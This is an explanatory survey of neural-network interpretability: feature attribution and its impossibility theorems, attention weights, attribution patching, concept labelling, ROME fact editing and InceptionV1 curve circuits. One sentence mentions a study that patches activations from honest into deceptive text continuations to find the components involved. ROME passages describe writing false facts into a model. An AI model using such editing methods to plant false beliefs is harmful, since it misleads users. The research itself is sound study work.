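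Researchers still use the check, and have extended it to sparse autoencoders. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomizing the weights of a modified vision transformer changed its maps considerably, and concludes that the model relies on the highlighted regions. The test can't establish this, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight pixels the model doesn't rely on.

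### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from a correctly computed attribution about how the output would change if one feature changed a little. Their theorems cover every method that is complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

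Because the function $f$ from above has a single input, completeness requires its attribution at $x=2$ to equal $f(2)-f(0)=1$. The straight line $x/2$ also gets 1, and so does a function that climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 2 at $x=1$ and falls back to 1 at $x=2$. Near $x=2$ the first function is flat, the second rises and the third falls, yet the attribution is the same, so the user cannot tell from it whether to raise or lower $x$.

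The general theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Suppose the user wants to tell behaviour A from behaviour B and looks only at the attribution. Call the lowest probability of recognizing A, over all models that behave in that way, the specificity, and the same for B the sensitivity. Then

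$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

This is a worst case, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks than on the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient could do better than these two on tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image test was probably too strict, because each feature was a single pixel and people read heat maps by region. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some support for working with regions. It proves that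 attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed.

Despite these theorems, the plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, and attributions are reliable for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and looking at the output, which anyone who can run the network can do.

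### Attention weights as explanations

Language researchers also used heat maps. Many papers coloured each word of a text by its attention weight and presented the result as the reason for the model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this claim on models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word.

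They first compared the attention weights with gradients, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for sorting hockey posts from baseball posts. Both figures rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. Agreement was probably lower with the recurrent network because its vector at each word's position also carries information about the surrounding words, so the attention weight there doesn't apply to that word alone.

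Next the researchers looked for different attention weights that would leave the model's output unchanged. In one negative review, the model's attention was on "waste", but they found that weights concentrated on "was" gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. They argued that the two words could not both be the reason for the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not this second argument. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each review and inserted them by hand, so no trained model had produced them. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the datasets couldn't be used to settle the question. On news articles, a model forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 with learned attention.

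Their most informative experiment gave the weights to a second, simpler network that processed each word without its context. When predicting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, this network scored 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, and 0.75 with the recurrent model's attention weights. It scored 0.50 with weights from a model trained to give the same answers but attend differently. The pattern was similar for two of the other three datasets, but on the third, about anemia, the alternative weights worked just as well. So attention weights carry information about which words matter for a task. This is a weaker claim than that the coloured heat maps explain individual answers, and the correlations are still evidence against that stronger claim.

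The search for alternative weights may also work mainly on easy tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the training method produced no such alternatives for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. These results all come from models with one attention layer, whereas a transformer has many heads in many layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. Where the pull towards the word was strong, average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both, so these averages did not predict whether the model would follow the instruction.

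### Attribution patching

Gradient attribution has had a more productive second life inside language models. To find out which components matter for an answer, researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. This intervention is called *activation patching*. It needs a separate run for every component and every prompt, so 1,000 components and 100 prompts take 100,000 runs. *Attribution patching*, which *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) credits to Neel Nanda, estimates all the effects for a prompt from one backward pass:

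$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)^{T}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and $M$ is the output score, such as the log-probability of the right answer. This is the linear approximation from the 2013 saliency maps, with an internal activation in place of the pixels. Unlike those maps, $\hat\Delta$ estimates the result of a specific intervention, which a researcher can carry out to check the estimate. *The Point of No Return* (2026), for example, compares a deceptive continuation of a text with an honest one, ranks a model's attention heads by this estimate, and then patches activations from the honest version into the deceptive one.

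The saturation problem also remains. If a component's activation is 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and the output depends on it through the function $f$ above, the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, while the true effect is −1. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the standard fix, which is again to use integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that the curvature of $M$ at the first prompt accounts for most of the error, and adds a term to the estimate to correct for it. This correction takes little compute, but it would not help with $f$, whose curvature at 2 is also zero.

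*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error on test prompts. The errors on a separate set of calibration prompts were similar and in the same direction, so a researcher can find the components with the largest errors in advance and measure those exactly.

The problem is not so easily fixed in other models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimates from attribution patching with the results of real patching in models that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. For one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between the two was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ranking that model's components by attribution patching would have been useless, and only the comparison with real patching revealed this.

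## Labelling units with concepts, and editing a model through them

Attribution can rank a network's components by their effect on an output, but it doesn't show what each component responds to. Researchers had mostly learned that by looking at pictures and naming what they saw. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this step. They combined several image collections in which people had marked the pixels belonging to nearly 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, cats and wooden surfaces. Then they measured which concept's marked regions best matched each unit's activation.

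### Labels from overlapping masks

The program runs every image through the network and finds the threshold that a unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k$. For each concept $c$, it compares this mask with the human-drawn mask $L_c$ using the *intersection over union* (IoU):

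$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

This is the number of pixels that both masks cover, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. The concept with the highest value becomes the unit's label. Take a tiny image, a threshold of 0.5, and

$$\text{activation}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0.9&0.8\\0.0&0.7&0.9&0.3\\0.1&0.1&0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix}\qquad
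\text{lamp}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unit exceeds the threshold at 5 pixels and the lamp covers 4. The two regions share 3 pixels and together cover 6, so the IoU is 3/6 = 0.5. If the 8 pixels outside the lamp show a wall, "wall" scores only 2/11 = 0.18. The calculation adds up the intersections and the unions over the whole data set before dividing, so if the unit also exceeds the threshold at 4 pixels of a second image that contains no lamp, the union grows to 10 and the score for "lamp" drops to 0.3.

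Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. All scores are low because a unit counts as active on only 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and contains the unit's entire active area, the score is still only 0.1. For a concept that covers 20% of the pixels, the score cannot exceed 0.025. Changing the 0.04 cut-off changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

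People agreed with many of the labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the data set had few suitable concepts for what those units detect. (The comparison covers only units for which the raters had accepted a human label to begin with, 194 of 256 in the last layer.)

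### The rotation test

A neuron's label means little if a random direction in activation space is just as likely to match a concept, and an earlier study of image networks had reported no difference between the two. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of the same last layer. They drew a random rotation matrix $Q$ and replaced each activation vector $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$, so that every new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could multiply by $Q^T$ and continue as before. If random directions matched concepts as well as the original units did, the number of different concepts matched by at least one unit should have stayed about the same after the rotation, but it fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the amount of rotation.

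So in this layer the neurons are special axes, as one would expect if ReLU acts on each individually. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), came to the same conclusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such advantage in BERT's residual stream, which has no preferred axes. The rotation test compares neurons only with random directions, so carefully chosen directions, such as those a sparse autoencoder learns without labels, could still match concepts better than neurons do.

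Training affects how many labelled concepts a network's units detect, even when accuracy barely changes. With batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training, AlexNet's accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but it had considerably fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes while it learns. Tripling the last layer to 768 units produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy, but increasing it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colours.

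### Logical formulas, for images and for sentences

A single word may be too simple to describe what a unit detects. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The search starts with single concepts, adds one concept to each, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU and repeats. In ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognize scenes, Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, has an IoU of 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports fields in general.

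The average IoU over the 512 units of the last convolutional layer rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, because the search can always keep a shorter formula if a longer one is no better. So Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 random units. They judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and that 31% of the units were polysemantic. Some of the meaningful formulas looked arbitrary at first, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the photographs showed that this unit responds to vertical rails, for which the data set has no label.

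They then applied the method to a recurrent network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were now single words, parts of speech and the share of words the two sentences have in common. Many neurons followed crude rules. For example, one responded when the word "nobody" appeared in the second sentence, and pushed the answer towards "contradiction".

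The two networks differed most in how the labels related to accuracy. In the image network, the better a formula fitted a neuron, the more often the network was right when that neuron was active (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network, the correlation was −0.60. Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the concepts available for labelling. Object names are relevant to recognizing a scene, but no rule about individual words can decide whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that fits such a rule is probably a shortcut. Because the comparison changed the architecture and the threshold as well as the kind of data, it does not show that neurons in language networks are generally less useful, only that neurons that are easier to label can be associated with lower accuracy.

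The formulas also helped Mu and Andreas fool the networks, much as the noodle patch had. A neuron that detected water that isn't blue contributed to the answer "swimming hole", and when they turned the water blue, several networks answered "grotto" instead. In the language task, the first sentence described three women preparing a meal, and they changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The network answered "contradiction", although the first sentence leaves open whether anyone else is cooking.

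*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search can miss the best formula. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco object that the search describes a small part of a neuron's behaviour because it keeps only activations above a high threshold. They look for separate formulas for several ranges of activation.

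### Concept activation vectors

Network Dissection starts with a unit and looks for a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a concept and look for its direction. To define "striped", a user collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the layer's activations for the two sets. The *concept activation vector* (CAV) $v_C$ is the vector of length 1 at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept, for an image $x$, is then

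$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v_C,$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and $h_k$ computes the score of class $k$ from it. If the gradient is (2, −1) and $v_C$ is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score. Kim and colleagues call their method TCAV (testing with CAVs). Its score is the fraction of the images in a class for which the sensitivity is positive.

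A classifier finds a direction that separates even two sets of random pictures, and this direction may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector typically 500 times, against different random sets, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of InceptionV1, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. "Striped" passed, as did "red" for fire engines and "female" for aprons, which is a gender stereotype.

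They also tested TCAV where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions into pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on sets in which different shares of the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see how much it relied on the picture itself. TCAV's scores tracked this closely. Fifty people looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. These participants were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

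The score counts a sensitivity of 0.001 the same as one of 10. If the sensitivities are close to zero, a slightly different set of random pictures can flip many signs at once, and *α-TCAV* (2026) shows that the resulting variance may persist even with more data. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that the vectors for one concept can be inconsistent between layers, mix in other concepts, and depend on where in the image the concept appears. A vector can also reflect only the examples used to make it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first.

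Work on language models often uses the same idea. A linear probe is the classifier from the first step, without the gradient. *CEBaB* (2022), which estimates how concepts in a text such as a review affect a model's prediction, adapts TCAV to text and uses the size of the sensitivity instead of counting signs. A *steering vector* is a direction used to intervene on the model. Researchers often compute it as the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of texts, such as polite and rude ones, and add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model writes. The sensitivity is a gradient, so it predicts only the effect of a very small step along the direction. A steering experiment measures the effect of a large step directly, though it too can produce unnatural activations.

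### Switching off trees in an image generator

A unit may be active where trees appear yet play no part in how the network handles them. This is easy to test in an image generator, because an experimenter can switch the unit off and see whether the trees disappear. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this in *GAN Dissection* (2018), using generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to turn random numbers into images, using feedback from a second network that learns to distinguish those images from photographs.

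They first labelled the generator's units as in Network Dissection, except that another trained network drew the masks, since nobody had annotated the generated images. They then made two versions of each image, one with a set of units $U$ forced to zero and one with the same units forced to a high constant. The *average causal effect* of the set on a concept $c$ is

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})],$$

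where $s_c$ marks the pixels that show the concept. Objects usually depended on more than one unit, and there are too many sets to try them all. The researchers therefore gave every unit a dial between 0 and 1, and used gradients to find settings with a large effect and few units.

The results partly confirmed the labels. In a generator of church pictures, removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images, according to *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. Almost half of the tree pixels remained, so the generator also represents trees outside those 20 units. Context also mattered, since no door appeared when the researchers switched on door units in the middle of a tree.

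### A layer as a memory

Zeroing units is an imprecise way to change a network. The generator added imitation watermarks to some of the church pictures, having learned them from stock photographs. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) checked 1,000 images and counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units that best matched the watermarks removed all those in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units still left 4 and began to damage the buildings. Changing one layer's weights along a single direction removed all the watermarks.

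The method treats the layer's weight matrix $W$ as an *associative memory*, which stores pairs of vectors. When the layer receives a key $k_i$, it returns a value $v_i\approx Wk_i$. In one of the generator's convolutional layers, a key is the 512 activations at one position, and its value is the patch of features that the layer produces around that position. Replacing domes with trees requires giving the key for "dome" a new value while changing the other pairs as little as possible.

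Write the old keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. Suppose training has found the $W$ with the smallest squared error $\|WK-V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WKK^T=VK^T.$$

The new matrix $W'$ should also keep this error small, but it must satisfy $W'k=v$ exactly for the pair being inserted. The standard way to impose such a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$. One sets to zero the derivative of

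$$\tfrac12\|W'K-V\|^2-\Lambda^T(W'k-v),$$

which gives $W'KK^T=VK^T+\Lambda k^T$. Subtracting the first equation and writing $C=KK^T$ leaves $(W'-W)C=\Lambda k^T$, and therefore

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^T.$$

To find $\Lambda$, multiply by $k$ and use the condition $W'k=v$:

$$\Lambda=\frac{v-Wk}{k^TC^{-1}k}.$$

The change has *rank one*, since every row of it is a multiple of the same vector $C^{-1}k$. With $W$ and $C$ both equal to the identity matrix, $k=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$, the old output is $Wk=(1,0)$, the error is $v-Wk=(-1,1)$, and the denominator is 1. Hence

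$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended, and the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). But the key (1, 1), which used to return (1, 1), now returns (0, 2). The output for any other key $q$ changes by $\Lambda\,(k^TC^{-1}q)$, so it stays the same only if $k^TC^{-1}q$ is zero. The matrix $C$ limits these unintended changes by concentrating the edit on combinations of coordinates that the stored keys rarely use. If $C$ had 4 and 1 on its diagonal and $k$ were (1, 1), then $C^{-1}k$ would be (0.25, 1), and most of the change would fall on the second coordinate, which the stored keys use less.

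Real layers contain nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues fixed the direction $C^{-1}k$ and found $\Lambda$ by optimization. When they replaced domes with spires, 92% of the dome pixels changed as intended. Retraining all the weights on the same request changed 41% as intended and altered the rest of the picture far more. Turning domes into trees was harder, with 49% of pixels changed as intended, against 10% for retraining. They also edited one layer of a kitchen generator so that adding a window removed reflections from a table, where it would normally add them. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) later used the same type of update on image classifiers, for example to make a network treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones.

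### Editing a fact in a language model

David Bau then applied the method to text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their *causal tracing* is a form of activation patching. They added strong random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. They then restored one internal state from a normal run and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

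Over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. MLP layers seemed to matter most at that token. Restoring their outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention layers. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring one layer at a time had almost no effect. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

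Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes the second weight matrix of one such MLP layer. The key $k$ is the vector of the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over texts with different random beginnings. To find $v$, the program optimizes the layer's output until the model predicts the new answer, such as "Paris", with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. It estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text and applies the formula above. The formula is exact because MLP layers have no nonlinear step after this matrix.

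They tested it on false statements, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine". Each score below is the percentage of prompts on which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative. For similar subjects the desired answer is the old one, because an edit about Pierre Curie should not change the model's answers about other physicists.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
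|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Retraining one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Retraining with small changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. It worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that the facts are stored there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to a language model that is not a transformer. Meng and colleagues report that human readers found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than text from the cautiously retrained one. They also note that an edit works in only one direction, so a model may complete "The Space Needle is in" with the new city and still name the Space Needle as a landmark of Seattle.

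### What a successful edit proves

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, questioned whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. If causal tracing finds that location, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect for that fact. They compared tracing effects with edit success fact by fact and found essentially no relation. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little effect. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. In one variant of the editing task, tracing did help predict success, but it still added little beyond the choice of layer.

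The architecture makes this less surprising. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and ROME optimizes $v$ until the model gives the new answer. A large enough addition in one layer can outweigh whatever the other layers contribute, including the original fact. Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing matched on average over many facts. That could be because edits generally work well in the middle layers, regardless of where any one fact is stored. The same doubt applies to the image generator, where a successful edit shows that the layer can control domes, but not that the network represents them only there.

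Editing also has side effects that the three scores don't measure. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers about related facts change after an edit. If a model learns that someone has a new mother, for example, it should also give a different answer about that person's siblings. ROME and similar methods often failed at this, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. A rank-one update inserts one pair of vectors, so there is little reason to expect it to correct every related fact.

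Sometimes a single ROME edit ruined the model. *The Fall of ROME* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced this to the denominator of the update formula. The denominator, $k^TC^{-1}k$, contains the same key twice, so it is always positive. But the published code used the averaged key in one place and the key from a text without a random beginning in the other. When the two keys differed strongly, mostly for subjects that were the first token of the text, the denominator could come close to zero and the update became enormous. Using the same kind of key in both places prevented the collapse, so the failure was due to the code and not to the idea of a layer as a memory.

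High scores for editing may also be partly due to how researchers measured success. On ROME's benchmark, the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, so an edit can count as a success even if the model would say neither. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by much the same group as *The Fall of ROME*, tested edited models by having them answer questions in their own words. Success fell below 40%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Many of the earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token and checked only whether it predicted each next token, so a model that got the first word wrong could still get the rest right.

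## Curve detectors and the first circuits

To explain how a layer's neurons compute their activations from the previous layer, one has to look at the weights between the two layers. Editing a layer doesn't explain this. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying InceptionV1's weights one connection at a time, much as biologists study cells. They based the proposal on three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of a neural network, and each corresponds to a direction in activation space, often a single neuron. The second is that weights join features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, known as *universality*, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

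"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its claims about features, circuits and universality speculative, and compared them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. If universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, also turned out to be wrong, circuits could still exist, but researchers would have to start afresh with every network and might study only a few important ones. The claim about circuits depends more directly on the claim about features than on universality. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five such meanings feeds into another with five, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

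### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The main test case was a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved lines and edges at a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that neurons detect anything as complex as an ear or a face. Curves are between the two in complexity. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues at OpenAI expected to spend a week studying the family, but spent months on it.

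Feature visualization always produced curves for these neurons, even with a diversity term. This is good evidence that the neurons don't respond equally strongly to something else, but it is little evidence about weaker activations. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 pieces of ImageNet photographs by hand for one of the ten neurons, number 379, without seeing the activations. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. He had drawn the same number of pieces from each activation range, so the rare strong activations were well represented. The pieces that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves at the expected angle.

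However, the neuron is active on only about 11% of pieces, and the number of pieces falls exponentially as the activation rises. Many pieces with weak activations had no curve that Cammarata could see. These pieces count for less if each one is weighted by its activation, which is closer to what later layers receive. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 10 on 99 images and 990 on one more, that one image is 1% of the cases but supplies half of the total activation. Weighted this way, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's activation.

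The researchers attribute the rest mainly to labelling errors and noise. When they visualized which neurons in the previous layer had caused an activation, they found faint curves in many of the pieces labelled "no curve". Cammarata had also looked at so many curves that he saw afterimages and could no longer trust his eyes on the subtle cases. This explanation is plausible, but it uses the network's activations to correct the labels that were supposed to test the network. The researchers claim only that any second function must be rare.

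Tests with rotated and artificial images gave clearer results. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one of the neurons, that neuron's activation fell along a bell-shaped curve while the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. Simple drawings of curves raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The colour of the curve hardly mattered, nor did whether the shape was filled in, and the neurons responded to a wide range of radii. A sharp corner activated them when one of its sides lay along the tangent of the preferred curve, and rounding the corner strengthened the response. But some changes in angle or curvature that a person would barely notice shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons are less dependable than their smooth tuning curves suggest.

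The ten neurons also leave gaps in the circle of orientations. Neurons that respond to two orientations at once fill them partly, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors in the gaps. Those detectors are not apparent from single neurons, so even for this family a list of neurons was incomplete. (Because neighbouring detectors overlap, one can also think of the ten as samples from a continuous family.)

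### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The layer before mixed3b contains detectors for lines and for smaller curves. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each large curve detector. This grid is an approximation, because the network computes the connection in two steps with a ReLU between them. The researchers ignored the ReLU and multiplied the two sets of weights together.

When the small and the large detector have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the large curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The large detector is therefore active when small curves lie along its arc, each pointing the way the arc points there. When the small detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. A simplified 3 by 3 version for an arch shows what this achieves:

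$$
W_{\cap}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad
W_{\cup}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\-1&0&-1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

$W_\cap$ multiplies the activations of the small arch detector and $W_\cup$ those of the small bowl detector. If an arch activates the small arch detector with strength 1 at the three marked positions, the sum is 3. A straight line along the middle row activates both small detectors weakly, say with strength 0.4 at each position. The arch detector then contributes 0.8 and the bowl detector −0.8, so the sum is 0. A bowl that passes through the two outer positions of the middle row gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Without the negative weights, the large detector would also respond to straight lines. The small detectors in InceptionV1 respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but the large ones do not. Inhibition by the opposite orientation is a likely reason.

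To get the circuit for a curve that bulges to the right, turn the grid by 90 degrees and connect it to the small detectors for that orientation:

$$
W_{)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show that InceptionV1's weights follow this rule approximately. If $T$ replaces every detector by its rotated copy, then

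$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)},$$

where $W_{a\to b}$ is the connection from detector $a$ to detector $b$, including their relative position. The property is called *equivariance*, because rotating the input has the same effect as exchanging the neurons. A convolutional network has it by design for shifts of the image. Nothing in the design enforces it for rotations, and the network learned that from photographs. InceptionV1 also contains copies of features in different sizes and colours, and mirrored copies in the middle layers. The copies are not always exact, and some families have a member missing.

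Equivariant features can be built from features that have no orientation. *High-low frequency detectors* respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Each detector takes input from one combination of neurons that responds to fine detail and another that responds to smooth areas, and rotating the same pattern of weights produces the detectors for other orientations. Other circuits combine oriented features into one that doesn't depend on orientation. A circle detector adds up small curves around a ring, so rotating the image doesn't change its response.

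Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half of the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for the direction of fur. The design guaranteed rotated copies but didn't guarantee that any would be curve detectors, so the prediction that curve detectors would form could have failed. The researchers judged the prediction's success by how similar the visualizations looked.

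The most demanding test of the curve circuit was to build it without training. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account that edge filters combine into lines, and lines and early curves into curves. On drawings of curves with many radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded approximately like the trained ones. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, describes the trained circuit as having around 50,000 weights and estimates that equivariance reduces what one has to understand by a factor of about 50. He also notes that the handmade circuit, unlike the trained one, was not robust to colours and textures. The described algorithm is therefore enough to detect curves in drawings, but the trained circuit also has many smaller weights that the researchers couldn't explain,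 and these may be what makes it work on photographs.

Olah and colleagues interpreted some deeper circuits the same way. A car detector has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its receptive field and from wheel detectors at the bottom. The dog-head circuit spans four layers, with one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other until a later neuron combines them and responds to heads facing either way. A less structured network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

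### Universality

The evidence for universality was much thinner, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four convolutional networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet). Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained to recognize places. A high correlation between neurons in different networks would not have shown that they detect the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies are active on many of the same photographs. Showing that circuits are universal would also require finding the same features in several layers of several networks and checking that the same pattern of weights connects them, which Olah and colleagues had not done.

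Vision transformers are a harder test of whether curve detectors recur than another convolutional network would be, because their architecture is so different. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes curve detectors in the second layer of one. Each responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. A sparse autoencoder found them as directions in the residual stream, so the feature recurred but the arrangement of one neuron per orientation did not. Dividing the image into patches also affected what the features detected, since a detector for L-shaped corners responded when a corner fitted the patch grid but not when the same corner was split between patches.

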